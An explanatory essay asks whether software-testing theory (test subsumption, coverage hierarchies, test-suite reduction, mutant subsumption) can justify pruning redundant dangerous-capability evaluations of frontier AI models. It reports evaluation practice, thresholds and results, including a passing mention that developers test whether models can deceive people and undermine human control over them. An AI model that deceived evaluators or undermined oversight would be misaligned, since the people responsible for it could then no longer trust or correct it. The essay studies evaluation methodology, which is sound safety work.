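# Test subsumption and dangerous-capability evaluations: can redundant AI evaluations be pruned?

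## Coverage criteria, dangerous-capability evaluations and the question that joins them

In software testing, one standard of thoroughness subsumes another if, for any program, every set of tests that meets the first also meets the second. Software engineers use this relation, called test subsumption, along with looser notions of redundancy, to work out which tests they can do without.

Dangerous-capability evaluations are a newer kind of test that checks whether an AI model can do things that would enable severe harm, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computers without human help. Developers run these evaluations before deciding whether to release a model, and the full set that a model goes through is called its battery. Batteries have become slow and expensive to run, and some of their evaluations seem to measure much the same thing.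 If success on one evaluation guaranteed success on another, evaluators could perhaps drop one of the two, as a programmer deletes a redundant test.

### Programs, test suites and coverage

A program's specification describes what the program should do. To test the program, someone runs it on chosen inputs and checks each output against the specification. These inputs and their checks form a test suite. Almost every program has too many possible inputs to try them all, so testers need a way to decide when a suite is thorough enough. A coverage criterion is a rule for deciding this. It lists the things a suite must exercise, called test requirements, and the suite counts as adequate once it has exercised all of them.

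Take an online shop that charges 5 for delivery and, according to its specification, waives the charge on orders of 50 or more. A programmer writes:

```
fee = 5
if total > 50:
    fee = 0
return fee
```

One test runs the program on an order of 60 and checks that the fee is 0. This run executes all four lines, so it satisfies statement coverage, the criterion whose test requirements are the program's statements. Branch coverage has a test requirement for each outcome of every decision in the program, including the outcome that skips the third line. To cover that outcome, the tester adds a test with an order of 20 and an expected fee of 5.

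The program is still wrong even though both tests pass. The programmer typed "greater than" where the specification needs "greater than or equal to", so a customer who spends exactly 50 pays for delivery. A test with an order of 50 would expose the fault, but it adds no branch coverage because it takes the same branch as the order of 20. A tester who kept only the tests that add branch coverage would discard it.

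*Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) surveys two decades of research on such rules and defines a criterion as a function C(p, s, t) of a program p, a specification s and a test suite t. In the simplest version, the function returns true or false, and the tester may stop once it returns true. In the graded version, it returns a number from 0 to 1, such as the share of branches that the suite has exercised. Neither result depends on whether the program's outputs were correct, which has to be checked separately.

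Researchers once hoped that passing an adequate test suite could prove a program correct. In the 1970s John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart described two conditions a criterion would have to meet for such a proof. A program would have to pass either all adequate suites or none, and for every error, at least one adequate suite would have to be able to reveal it. According to Zhu and colleagues, researchers soon found that no computable criterion meets both conditions, and they turned to practical approximations.

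One of these criteria grades a suite by the faults it detects. A mutant is a copy of the program with one small fault added, such as changing the 50 in the second line to 55. The suite kills the mutant if at least one test gives a different output on the copy than on the original. The orders of 60 and 20 give the same fees on both versions, so this mutant survives them.

### What a dangerous-capability evaluation measures

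*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a capability as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". By this definition, an impressive skill isn't necessarily dangerous, and the same answer can matter a great deal or hardly at all depending on who receives it. A model may explain uranium enrichment well, but a novice who reads the explanation still has no centrifuges and is about as far from a weapon as before. The same explanation could matter more to a state with a nuclear industry.

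*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes how to turn a worry of this kind into a test. The designer starts with the decision that the result will inform, then names a threat, identifies the capabilities that would make a critical difference to someone carrying it out, and sets the level at which each becomes dangerous. In the paper's running example, an official deciding whether to allow a model's release fears that software developers employed at a power plant or similar site could use the model to attack the site. One critical capability is moving between machines on the site's network while running malicious code, and a reasonable threshold would be doing so without setting off standard security software. General programming skill is not critical here, because the insiders already have it.

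Most dangerous-capability evaluation focuses on a few domains. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the large developers in this industry body typically test for capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and autonomous AI research and development. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive people and undermine their control over it. Evaluators can rarely let a model carry out the harmful act, so they rely heavily on proxy tasks, which are safe substitutes.

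The formats differ considerably in what they cost and what they can establish. Question sets are the simplest. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, for example, tests knowledge close to what an attacker would want. Agent tasks give the model tools and a computer. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In RE-Bench, a suite from the evaluation group METR, it has up to eight hours on each of seven research-engineering problems. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model by hand, acting as attackers.

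Trials with human participants come closest to measuring the outcome of interest, which is what people can do with the model that they could not do without it. CSIS cites one study in which non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial of 153 participants that found no significant effect of using mid-2025 models on whether people completed the multi-stage physical work. The two tasks are neighbouring steps on one pathway, but the benefit in writing protocols did not visibly carry over to the laboratory work.

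A trial can also compare two models. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight.

### From scores to a threshold decision

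Developers publish safety policies that set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they will require stronger safeguards. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation.

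GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of writing exploits for known software flaws. Known flaws may appear in training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra did far better on it than its predecessor. Experts then had the model attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown flaws and chained them into working attacks. The company concluded that Astra met the threshold and delayed parts of its development and release while strengthening the safeguards. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI had a reason for each of the three tests, but someone looking to save money would still ask whether the benchmarks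 added anything to what the experts found.

Verdicts that a model falls below a threshold tend to be less clear-cut. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. On a test of running influence campaigns, a variant without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive. The test appeared saturated, meaning that current models score too close to the top to be told apart, and its targets were simulated people.

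### Why evaluators want shorter batteries

Time is one reason. In *Optimal stopping*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that evaluations are becoming longer and more expensive while rapid release cycles leave less time to run them. Anthropic, for example, published its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026 (the date given in MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*), followed by cards for Claude Opus 5 and, on 1 September, Mythos 5.1. That makes at least three sets of threshold judgements in little more than three months.

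Evaluators cannot simply give each task less computing, because a smaller budget can hide what a model is able to do. Models read and write text in small units called tokens, and the number of tokens a model may use limits how long it can keep working. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a suite of narrow cyber tasks in which models solved about 8% only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. In another test, a simulated attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million. Some leading evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens.

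As for money, most of the published prices are for general benchmarks, so they are only a rough guide to what a dangerous-capability battery costs. The closest to the purpose are tests of AI research skill, for which *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives estimates per model:

| Evaluation | What the model does | Cost of one pass |
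|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Seven research-engineering problems | $140 to $840 in computing time |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replicates 20 research papers | about $9,500 |

Running each task once gives little information about reliability, and repeated runs multiply the cost. The same article puts the cost of running nine models on nine agent benchmarks at about $40,000, or $320,000 with eight runs of everything. Mathematics benchmarks can cost as much as that single-run total or more. Running nine models on *AutoformBench* (2026) cost $125,606, of which 61.8% went on runs that failed. If dangerous-capability tasks follow the same pattern, much of the money spent on them goes on failed runs, which are the reassuring results. One speaker in the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* guessed that thorough and timely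 evaluation of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year.

Human trials are even harder to fit in. The Frontier Model Forum calls full simulations of a threat "extremely resource intensive" and doubts that developers can run them for every model. It describes a sequence that already avoids some of this work by putting simulation last. A developer may begin by comparing a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model it has already judged safe, which takes days. If the comparison is inconclusive, the developer tests for skills that experts regard as bottlenecks, which takes from a few days to a couple of weeks near a threshold.

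Developers rely on such comparisons. Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 5 to be below its threshold for automated AI research because the model was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. Anthropic was inferring the model's ability from evaluations that measure it only partly. Anyone who wants to prune a battery of evaluations needs such inferences to be sound.

### The proposed correspondence

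Software testing has a developed theory of when one standard of testing makes another unnecessary. To apply it to dangerous-capability evaluations, one would have to match the parts of the two fields roughly as follows.

| Software testing | Dangerous-capability evaluation |
|---|---|
| Program under test | AI model |
| Fault | Dangerous capability |
| Test requirement, such as a branch | Step in a threat pathway |
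| Adequate test suite | Sufficient battery |

In the table, a failed software test corresponds to a dangerous-capability task that the model completes, because the first detects a fault and the second detects a dangerous capability. Failure is therefore bad news in software testing but reassuring in a dangerous-capability evaluation. In both fields, a detection is much stronger evidence than the absence of one. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra complained in 1972 that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. Similarly, a model that fails a task might have succeeded with better prompting or a larger budget.

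The third row is the loosest, because a tool can read a program's branches off its source code, whereas experts have to list the steps of a threat pathway and may leave some out. Subsumption between coverage criteria concerns which parts of a program the tests exercise, and it holds whatever the program outputs. An evaluator who wants to skip a test needs a claim about outcomes, that any model that succeeds on one evaluation would also succeed on another. Subsumption also holds for every program, including those not yet written. The question is whether anything so general can hold between dangerous-capability evaluations, or whether their scores have only risen and fallen together in the models tested so far.

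## What it means for one coverage criterion to subsume another

Criterion C1 subsumes criterion C2 if, for every program p, every specification s and every test suite t, t is adequate under C2 whenever it is adequate under C1. This is the definition that Zhu and colleagues give, and it is a demanding one. A single program with a single suite that satisfies C1 but not C2 refutes the claim, however many programs have agreed with it before. (Testers also speak of one mutant subsuming another, but that relation holds between planted faults, not between criteria.)

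Every criterion subsumes itself. If C1 subsumes C2 and C2 subsumes C3, then C1 subsumes C3, because a suite that satisfies C1 must satisfy C2 and therefore C3. Two criteria that subsume each other accept the same suites, so they can be treated as the same criterion. Subsumption is therefore a partial order. In *A Formal Evaluation of Data Flow Path Selection Criteria*, Clarke, Podgurski and colleagues (1988) say that C1 strictly subsumes C2 if C1 subsumes C2 but C2 does not subsume C1, and that the two are incomparable if neither subsumes the other.

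The rules "execute every statement" and "run at least ten tests" are incomparable. On the delivery program, one order of 60 executes every statement but is only one test, while ten orders of 20 never reach the line that waives the fee. According to *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), coverage criteria are generally incomparable with criteria that count killed mutants, and most coverage criteria for neural networks are probably incomparable with each other.

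Subsumption is also weaker than containment. A suite that satisfies the stronger criterion must satisfy the weaker one, but it need not include the tests another tester chose for the weaker one. For example, orders of 60 and 20 give the delivery program full branch coverage, and so full statement coverage, without including the order of 70 that another tester may have used for statement coverage.

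### From statements to branches to paths

Proofs about coverage use a program's flow graph, in which each node is a block of statements that always run together and each edge is a possible jump from one block to the next. The delivery program has three nodes. Node A sets the fee to 5 and checks whether the total is over 50, node B sets the fee to 0, and node C returns the fee. The edges run from A to B, from A to C and from B to C. An order of 60 follows the path A, B, C, and an order of 20 follows A, C.

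Statement coverage requires a suite to visit every node, and branch coverage requires it to take every edge. To prove that branch coverage subsumes statement coverage, take any suite that covers every edge, and any node n. By the definition of a flow graph, n lies on some path from the start of the program to its end, so at least one edge begins or finishes at n. Some test in the suite takes that edge. A run that takes an edge passes through both of its ends, so the test visits n. The same argument works for every other node, so the suite satisfies statement coverage. (The argument needs a graph with at least two nodes. A program with no decisions may have only one, and then any run covers everything.)

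The converse is false. An order of 60 visits every statement (A, B and C) but never takes the edge from A to C. Because the program has an "if" without an "else", no statement runs only when the waiver is skipped, so statement coverage cannot require a test that skips it.

The proof uses only the flow graph. It doesn't depend on what the statements compute, whether the outputs are right or how the tester chose the inputs, so the result holds for every program that has a flow graph and every suite run on it. If a researcher had instead measured a thousand programs and found that suites with high branch coverage also had high statement coverage, that would be a correlation, and the next program could be an exception.

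The proof that branch coverage subsumes statement coverage applies only to suites that cover every branch. A suite that covers half of the branches can cover almost any share of the statements. In the delivery program, an order of 20 alone exercises one of the two decision outcomes and three of the four lines. If the programmer replaced the line that waives the fee with a hundred lines of code, the same order would still exercise half of the outcomes but only 3 of 103 lines.

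Above branch coverage stands path coverage, which requires every path from the start of the program to its end. It subsumes branch coverage because every edge lies on at least one such path. To see that it is strictly stronger, suppose the shop also offers express delivery, which according to the specification doubles the delivery charge:

```
fee = 5
if total > 50:
    fee = 0
if express:
    fee = fee * 3
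return fee
```

The programmer has typed 3 instead of 2. A tester tries an express order of 60 and a standard order of 20. Together they exercise both outcomes of both decisions, so branch coverage is complete. Both tests pass, because the charge on the express order is zero whether it is doubled or tripled. But the program has four paths, and the tests follow only two. Path coverage would also require a small express order, which costs 15 instead of 10 and exposes the mistake.

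Path coverage soon becomes impractical. Twenty decisions of this kind in a row produce more than a million paths, although two tests can still cover every branch. If a loop can repeat any number of times, the number of paths is infinite and no finite suite can cover them all. Path coverage also doesn't guarantee that testers find every fault, because a program can handle some inputs correctly and others incorrectly even when they follow the same path. Testing the original delivery program with orders of 60 and 20 covers both of its paths but misses the fault at exactly 50.

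### Criteria that follow the data

In *Selecting Software Test Data Using Data Flow Information*, Rapps and Weyuker (1985) sought criteria between branch and path coverage that a finite test suite could meet. They reasoned that a tester learns little from running a computation if nothing uses the result. Their criteria therefore track each place where a variable receives a value (a definition) and each place where the program reads that value (a use), whether in a calculation or a decision.

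In the express program, either the fee of 5 from the first line or the fee of 0 can reach the multiplication. In the tester's two orders, only the 0 does. A criterion that requires a test for every pair of definition and use would also require a small express order, which exposes the fault.

Rapps and Weyuker arranged nine criteria in a hierarchy, with statement, branch and path coverage among them. Leaving out two hybrids, they are:

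| Criterion | What the suite must exercise |
|---|---|
| All-paths | Every path from start to end |
| All-du-paths | Every route from a definition to each of its uses, apart from routes that repeat loops |
| All-uses | At least one route from each definition to each of its uses |
| All-p-uses | At least one route from each definition to each decision outcome that depends on it |
| All-edges | Every branch |
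| All-nodes | Every statement |
| All-defs | At least one route from each definition to some use of it |

In the chain from all-paths down to all-nodes, each criterion strictly subsumes the one below it. All-defs is outside this chain. All-uses subsumes all-defs, but all-defs neither subsumes nor is subsumed by all-p-uses, all-edges or all-nodes.

Most of the steps follow directly from the definitions, but the step from all-p-uses to all-edges needs a longer argument. Whether a run takes an edge out of a decision depends on some variable, which must have received its value earlier. All-p-uses therefore requires a test that runs from the point where the variable received its value through that edge. The remaining edges are also covered, because any run that takes the right decision edge has to continue along them. The proof assumes that the program contains at least one decision, and that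 every variable it reads has received a value on some path leading to that read.

Neither all-defs nor branch coverage subsumes the other, although Rapps and Weyuker at first expected all-defs to be stronger. Suppose a program reads an order total and prints "free delivery" if the total is over 50. The only definition is the reading of the total, and an order of 20 uses that value in the decision. That one test satisfies all-defs but misses the branch that prints the message. Now suppose a program awards 10 loyalty points for large orders and displays the points only to members. A large order from a non-member and a small order from a member together exercise every branch, but neither test displays the 10 points, so the suite fails all-defs.

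Their example is a square-root program with two statements in the wrong order. Two paths can cover every branch but miss the error, because neither uses the wrongly computed value. All-defs requires a test that uses that value. But a suite can satisfy all-defs without ever running the branch that rejects invalid input, and would then miss a fault there. The hybrid that adds a calculation use wherever a value has no decision use covers both the wrongly computed value and the rejection branch.

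### How exact definitions decide the matter

Subsumption results are easy to get wrong. When Clarke and colleagues restated three families of data-flow criteria in one notation, they found errors in several published accounts of how the criteria relate. One family, by Janusz Laski and Bogdan Korel, requires tests of the different combinations of definitions that can reach a statement. Even its strongest member does not subsume statement coverage, which only requires running each statement once. For example, suppose a program reads a number and prints 1 if the number is 1, and 0 otherwise. The program uses only the input value, and only in the decision, so a single run with the input 1 exercises the only combination but never prints 0. Clarke and colleagues repaired the criterion by also requiring each outcome of a decision, so that it subsumes all-uses.

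A second family of criteria, from Simeon Ntafos, requires tests of chains in which one computed value feeds into the next. Clarke and colleagues showed that none of these criteria subsumes all-defs, because the chains are not allowed to visit the same statement twice. In *A Comparison of Some Structural Testing Strategies*, Ntafos (1988) attributed this to the word "distinct", which had been included in the original definition by mistake. Without that word, even the weakest of the criteria subsumes all-uses.

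Recent papers also disagree about whether prime path coverage subsumes edge-pair coverage, which requires tests to cover every two consecutive edges. A simple path repeats no node, except that it may end where it began, and a prime path is a simple path that is not part of a longer one. *Prime Path Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (2025) gives an example with two decisions in a row, which has 41 simple paths but only 4 prime ones, and running the 4 covers all 41. *Efficient Prime Paths Generation* (2026) lists edge-pair coverage among the criteria that prime path coverage subsumes. But Rechtberger, Bures and Ahmed (2022), in *Overview of Test Coverage Criteria for Test Case Generation from Finite*, classify the two as incomparable. Their counterexample is a node with an edge back to itself. Edge-pair coverage requires a test that follows that edge twice in succession, while prime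 path coverage requires following it only once.

Both positions can be defended because they rest on different assumptions about graphs. If no node has an edge to itself, any two consecutive edges form a simple path, which must be part of some prime path, so the subsumption holds. Clarke and colleagues exclude edges from a node to itself. Anyone who relies on a subsumption result has to check that their programs meet the proof's assumptions.

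### Paths that no input can follow

A flow graph may contain paths that the program can never take. If a loop always runs five times, the graph still has paths that go round it twice or six times. A program may also contain statements that no input reaches, called dead code, in which case no suite can satisfy statement coverage. The hierarchy still holds by definition, because a counterexample would require an adequate suite and none exists, but it is then of no use to the tester.

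Using a testing tool they had built, Frankl and Weyuker (1988) found that for many programs, no test suite could satisfy a given data-flow criterion. In *An Applicable Family of Data Flow Testing Criteria*, they therefore defined a feasible version of each criterion, which requires only what some input can exercise. Every program has a suite that satisfies the feasible version, but restricting the criteria this way changes which ones subsume which others.

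Branch coverage still subsumes statement coverage when both criteria require only what some input can execute. If an input reaches a statement beyond the start of the program, it arrives along an edge, so that edge is feasible. A suite that takes every feasible edge will therefore reach the statement.

All-du-paths is weakened most when infeasible paths are excluded. Frankl and Weyuker describe a program that reads two numbers, goes through a loop a fixed number of times, and then takes one of two branches depending on one of the numbers. Every feasible path from the reading of that number to the branch repeats the loop. All-du-paths requires only paths that don't repeat loops, and those are infeasible here, so the feasible version drops them. A single run then satisfies it, leaving one of the two branches untested. Although all-du-paths was the strongest finite criterion in the family, its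 feasible version doesn't subsume even the feasible version of statement coverage.

All-uses stops subsuming branch coverage for a different reason. Suppose a decision depends on a variable that gets its value only in dead code. No feasible path leads from that definition to the decision, so feasible all-uses doesn't require a test of either outcome. The program may still take either branch, depending on what is in memory. Frankl and Weyuker proved that all-uses again subsumes branch coverage if every feasible decision edge lies on some feasible path that first assigns values to the decision's variables. It is reasonable to expect this of a program, but no algorithm can check it in every case.

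No algorithm can always determine whether an adequate suite exists for the original criteria. An adequate suite always exists for the feasible versions, but no algorithm can always determine whether a given suite is adequate. A tester who sees an untested branch may not know whether a test is missing or no input can reach that branch.

### Subsumption and finding faults

The definition of subsumption concerns only which test suites count as adequate, although people usually want the stronger criterion because they expect it to find more faults. Frankl and Weyuker (1993) proved in *A formal analysis of the fault-detecting ability of testing methods* that one criterion can subsume another and still be worse at detecting faults.

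A hypothetical program accepts the digits 0 to 9 and gives wrong outputs for 7, 8 and 9. One criterion requires at least one test from 0 to 4, and a second requires at least one test from 0 to 9. Any suite that satisfies the first criterion also satisfies the second, so the first subsumes the second. The subsumption is strict because a suite containing only the input 8 satisfies the second criterion but not the first.

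Suppose first that the tester knows the criterion and draws a test at random from the range it requires. Under the narrower criterion, the test comes from 0 to 4, where the program always works, so the probability of detecting the fault is 0. Under the wider criterion, that probability is 3 in 10.

Now suppose that the tester ignores the criterion while generating tests. They draw from all ten inputs, each equally likely, and consult the criterion only to find out when to stop. The wider criterion is satisfied after one draw, which finds the fault with probability 0.3. Under the narrower criterion, each draw has three possible results:

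- With probability 0.3 the draw is 7, 8 or 9, and the tester has found the fault.
- With probability 0.5 it is between 0 and 4, and testing stops.
- With probability 0.2 it is 5 or 6. The tester has learned nothing and draws again.

If q is the probability of finding the fault before testing stops, then q = 0.3 + 0.2q, which gives q = 0.375.

| How the tester chooses inputs | "One test from 0 to 4" | "One test from 0 to 9" |
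|---|---|---|
| One draw from the required range | 0 | 0.3 |
| Draws from all ten until the criterion is met | 0.375 | 0.3 |

The reversal is an instance of a general result. Zhu (1996), in *A formal analysis of the subsume relation between software test adequacy criteria*, called the two situations the prior and posterior testing scenarios. Zhu proved that in the posterior scenario, where the criterion serves only as a stopping rule, a subsuming criterion is guaranteed to detect faults at least as well as the criterion it subsumes.

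Suppose two testers work through the same random sequence of inputs, and one stops when the suite satisfies C1 and the other when it satisfies C2. If C1 subsumes C2, a suite that satisfies C1 also satisfies C2, so the C1 tester never stops first. In this scenario, the C1 suite therefore contains every test in the C2 suite and finds everything that the C2 suite finds.

The guarantee comes from running more tests. In the example, the narrower criterion takes two draws on average and the wider one takes a single draw. A tester who ran two random tests would find the fault with probability 1 − 0.7², or 0.51, which is better than 0.375. Ntafos warned in 1988 that subsumption does not make one testing strategy better than another, because it ignores the effort each requires. The usefulness of Zhu's theorem also depends on how people work. A developer who reads a coverage report and writes a test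 for each missing branch is closer to the prior scenario, where there is no such guarantee.

Experiments can show how often a stronger criterion helps in practice. Zhu and colleagues describe one by Phyllis Frankl and Stewart Weiss, who generated many adequate suites for nine small programs and counted how many exposed an error. All-uses was more effective than branch coverage on five of the nine programs, and on four when they compared suites of similar size. This is some evidence that all-uses leads testers to better inputs, not just more of them, but the experiment covered only nine small programs and found no such advantage on five of them.

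### What a stronger guarantee would take

Frankl and Weyuker also looked for relations between criteria that would guarantee better fault detection when testers choose inputs to fit the criterion. They treated a criterion as a list of regions of the input space that requires at least one test from each region. For criteria of this kind, C1 subsumes C2 exactly when, for every program and specification, every region of C2 contains some region of C1. This doesn't guarantee better detection in the ten-input example because the smaller region can lie entirely where the program works.

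Their stronger relations prevent this by requiring the regions of C1 to include every part of each C2 region. C1 covers C2 if each region of C2 is the union of some regions of C1. It partitions C2 if the C1 regions in each union also do not overlap. The "proper" versions of both relations add that, across all the unions, each C1 region can be used no more times than it appears in C1's list.

A criterion that requires one test from 0 to 4 and another from 5 to 9 properly partitions a criterion that requires one test from 0 to 9. The test from 0 to 4 never fails, and the test from 5 to 9 fails with probability 0.6, so the pair detects the fault with probability 0.6. The probability is 0.3 for a single test drawn from the whole range and 0.51 for two.

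The split criterion does at least as well as the original because the failure rate of a whole region is a weighted average of the failure rates of its parts. At least one part must therefore have a failure rate as high as the whole region's. One test from that part is at least as likely to find a fault as one test from the whole region, and tests from the other parts cannot reduce the chance of finding one. This argument assumes that testers draw at random within each region, so it does not apply if they pick the most convenient input each time.

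Someone who deletes tests would prefer a guarantee that doesn't depend on probabilities. In *Comparing test sets and criteria in the presence of hypotheses*, Hierons considers the strictest version, in which suite T1 is at least as good as suite T2, and can safely replace it, if every program that fails on T2 also fails on T1. But if "every program" includes every computable function, this is true only when T1 contains all the tests in T2, so no test is redundant unless it is a duplicate. If T2 includes an input x that T1 lacks, some possible program is correct on every input except x, and only T2 would catch it.

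A tester can show that more tests are redundant by assuming something about the program, and the hypotheses in Hierons's title are assumptions of this kind. For example, the tester might assume that order totals are whole numbers and that the delivery program charges 5 below some cut-off, possibly the wrong one, and nothing from the cut-off upwards. Testing orders of 49 and 50 is then enough. If the program charges 5 for the first and nothing for the second, its cut-off must be 50, and it will pass every other test of the delivery charge. Those other tests are therefore redundant, even though the two-test suite doesn't include them. They stop being redundant if the assumption is wrong, for instance because the program also charges 5 on an order of exactly 73.

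## How redundant software tests are removed, and what is lost

Almost no test is redundant by the strict standard that Hierons considers, because for almost any test, some possible program fails only that test. Programmers who need a faster suite use a weaker standard. In what researchers call test-suite reduction, they delete a test if the remaining tests still meet every requirement that the full suite met, and they use the smaller suite on all later versions of the program.

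The redundancy of a test is easy to confuse with subsumption between criteria, and also with implication between individual requirements. These relations differ in how widely they hold:

| Relation | What it means | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion subsumes another | Any suite that satisfies C1 also satisfies C2 | Every program, every suite |
| One requirement implies another | Any test that meets requirement r1 also meets r2 | One program, every test |
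| A test is redundant | The other tests in the suite meet all of its requirements | One program, one suite |

All three occur in the delivery program. Branch coverage subsumes statement coverage there, as it does in every program with a decision. Any test that covers the line waiving the fee also covers the line returning it, although a programmer could change that by rearranging the code. And if the suite contains orders of 60 and 70, each makes the other redundant because both exercise the same code. A tester can delete either but not both, and so has to check for redundancy again after every deletion.

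Implications between requirements reduce the number that a tester has to aim for. Chaim, Baral and colleagues worked out these implications for the all-uses criterion in *Efficiently Finding Data Flow Subsumptions*. A short program that finds the largest number in a list has 24 all-uses requirements, and any suite that meets a certain 5 of them meets all 24. Across 18 programs, meeting 29% of the requirements was enough, on average, to meet them all. The algorithm derives the implications from the flow graph, so they hold even for untried inputs. Some of them assume that the program runs to the end, however. If the delivery program crashed just after waiving the fee, the test would never reach the return.

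### Choosing which tests to keep

Reduction is a case of a standard problem in computer science called set cover: given a collection of sets, find the fewest that together contain every element. Here each test is the set of requirements that it meets. Suppose there are six requirements and three tests:

- Test A meets requirements 1, 2 and 3.
- Test B meets requirements 4, 5 and 6.
- Test C meets requirements 2, 3, 4 and 5.

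The usual method is the greedy algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the test that meets the most requirements still outstanding:

1. C meets four requirements, while A and B meet three each. The algorithm keeps C, which leaves requirements 1 and 6.
2. A and B each meet one of these. The algorithm breaks the tie arbitrarily and keeps A, which leaves requirement 6.
3. Only B meets requirement 6, so the algorithm keeps B and stops.

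It has kept all three tests, although A and B would have been enough. A final check for redundant tests would remove C here, since A and B together meet every requirement that C meets. Starting with the tests that no others can replace would also avoid the mistake. Only A meets requirement 1 and only B meets requirement 6, so every adequate suite contains both.

Neither remedy always produces the smallest suite. Deleting redundant tests one at a time can also leave more tests than necessary. Suppose one test meets requirement 1, another meets requirement 2, and a third meets both. If the tester checks the third test first, they will delete it as redundant because the other two already meet both requirements. Those two tests then remain, although the third alone would have been enough.

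No known algorithm finds the smallest suite quickly in every case. But if no test meets more than d requirements, the greedy algorithm keeps at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d times as many tests as necessary, which is about 2.1 times for d = 4 and 5.2 times for d = 100. *MINTS* describes a tool that instead uses general-purpose optimisation solvers to search for the true minimum, and gives initial evidence that this is practical for real programs.

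A smaller suite with the same coverage isn't necessarily better, though. If the delivery program has tests with orders of 20, 50 and 60, covering every branch requires the order of 60 and either of the other two, but only the order of 50 exposes the program's fault. The algorithm has no basis for choosing the 50 over the 20, so which one it keeps may depend on which comes first in the file.

### Mutants that make other mutants redundant

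Testers can avoid some of these accidents by reducing a suite against mutants instead of branches, so that the reduced suite must still kill every mutant the full suite kills. But tools generate thousands of mutants even for small programs, and most add nothing.

Mutant A subsumes mutant B if at least one input kills A and every input that kills A also kills B. A is therefore harder to kill. In *Subsumption, Correctness and Relative Correctness*, AlBlwi, Marsit and colleagues (2024) express this as a subset relation between the sets of inputs that kill each mutant. They also prove that removing a subsumed mutant does not make a set of mutants any worse at judging test suites.

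The delivery program's decision, "total > 50", is simple enough to work through completely. A mutation tool can replace it in eight ways, and whether an order kills the resulting mutant depends only on whether its total is below, at or above 50:

| Replacement | Below 50 | Exactly 50 | Above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| total >= 50 | | kills | |
| total != 50 | kills | | |
| false (never waive) | | | kills |
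| true (always waive) | kills | kills | |
| total == 50 | | kills | kills |
| total < 50 | kills | | kills |
| total <= 50 | kills | kills | kills |
| not (total > 50) | kills | kills | kills |

A suite that kills the mutants in the first three rows must contain an order of each kind, so it also kills the other five. These three form a minimal mutant set. In *Optimizing Mutation Testing by Discovering Dynamic Mutant Subsumption Relations*, Guimarães, Fernandes and colleagues found the same three for any decision of the form "a > b" by running generated tests on tiny programs.

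Redundant mutants make a test suite look better than it is. Orders of 20 and 60 kill seven of the eight mutants, a score of 88%, but only two of the three that are not redundant. The surviving mutant, "total >= 50", happens to be what the programmer should have written, so the order that would kill it would also expose the real fault.

For most programs nobody can draw up such a table, because there are too many inputs to try, so testers approximate it from the tests they have. Kurtz, Ammann and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing the Validity of Selective Mutation with Dominator Mutants*, say that one mutant dynamically subsumes another if at least one available test kills the first and every available test that kills the first also kills the second. Ammann, Delamaro and Offutt (2014), in *Establishing Theoretical Minimal Sets of Mutants*, had shown how to use this relation to find a minimal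 set of mutants efficiently. The tester groups mutants that exactly the same tests kill, discards every group that another group subsumes, and keeps one mutant from each remaining group. This is easier than finding the smallest test suite because a single mutant is enough to make another redundant, whereas it may take several tests together to replace one.

One new test can overturn the result. Suppose the tester has only the orders of 20 and 60. The order of 60 kills both "total == 50" and "false", and the order of 20 kills neither. The two mutants appear interchangeable, so the tester keeps "total == 50" and discards "false". A new order of 50 then kills "total == 50" but not "false", which shows that the mutants are not interchangeable. A suite with orders of 20 and 50 now kills every mutant that the tester kept, yet it never checks that large orders get free delivery. Among mutants that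 some test already kills, further tests can disprove apparent subsumptions but cannot create new ones. A table of AI models and the evaluations they pass has the same form, so a new model could disprove an apparent implication between evaluations in the same way.

Kurtz and colleagues measured redundancy in seven small C programs, using 512 tests for each. The programs averaged nearly 4,850 mutants each. The tests killed about 4,040 of them, and a minimal set of mutants contained about 40, so roughly 99% of the killed mutants were redundant. A project description on the University of Skövde's *Birgitta Lindström* page gives the share as at least 90% and sometimes up to 99%. These shares depend on the available tests, so with more tests, some of the discarded mutants could turn out to be needed.

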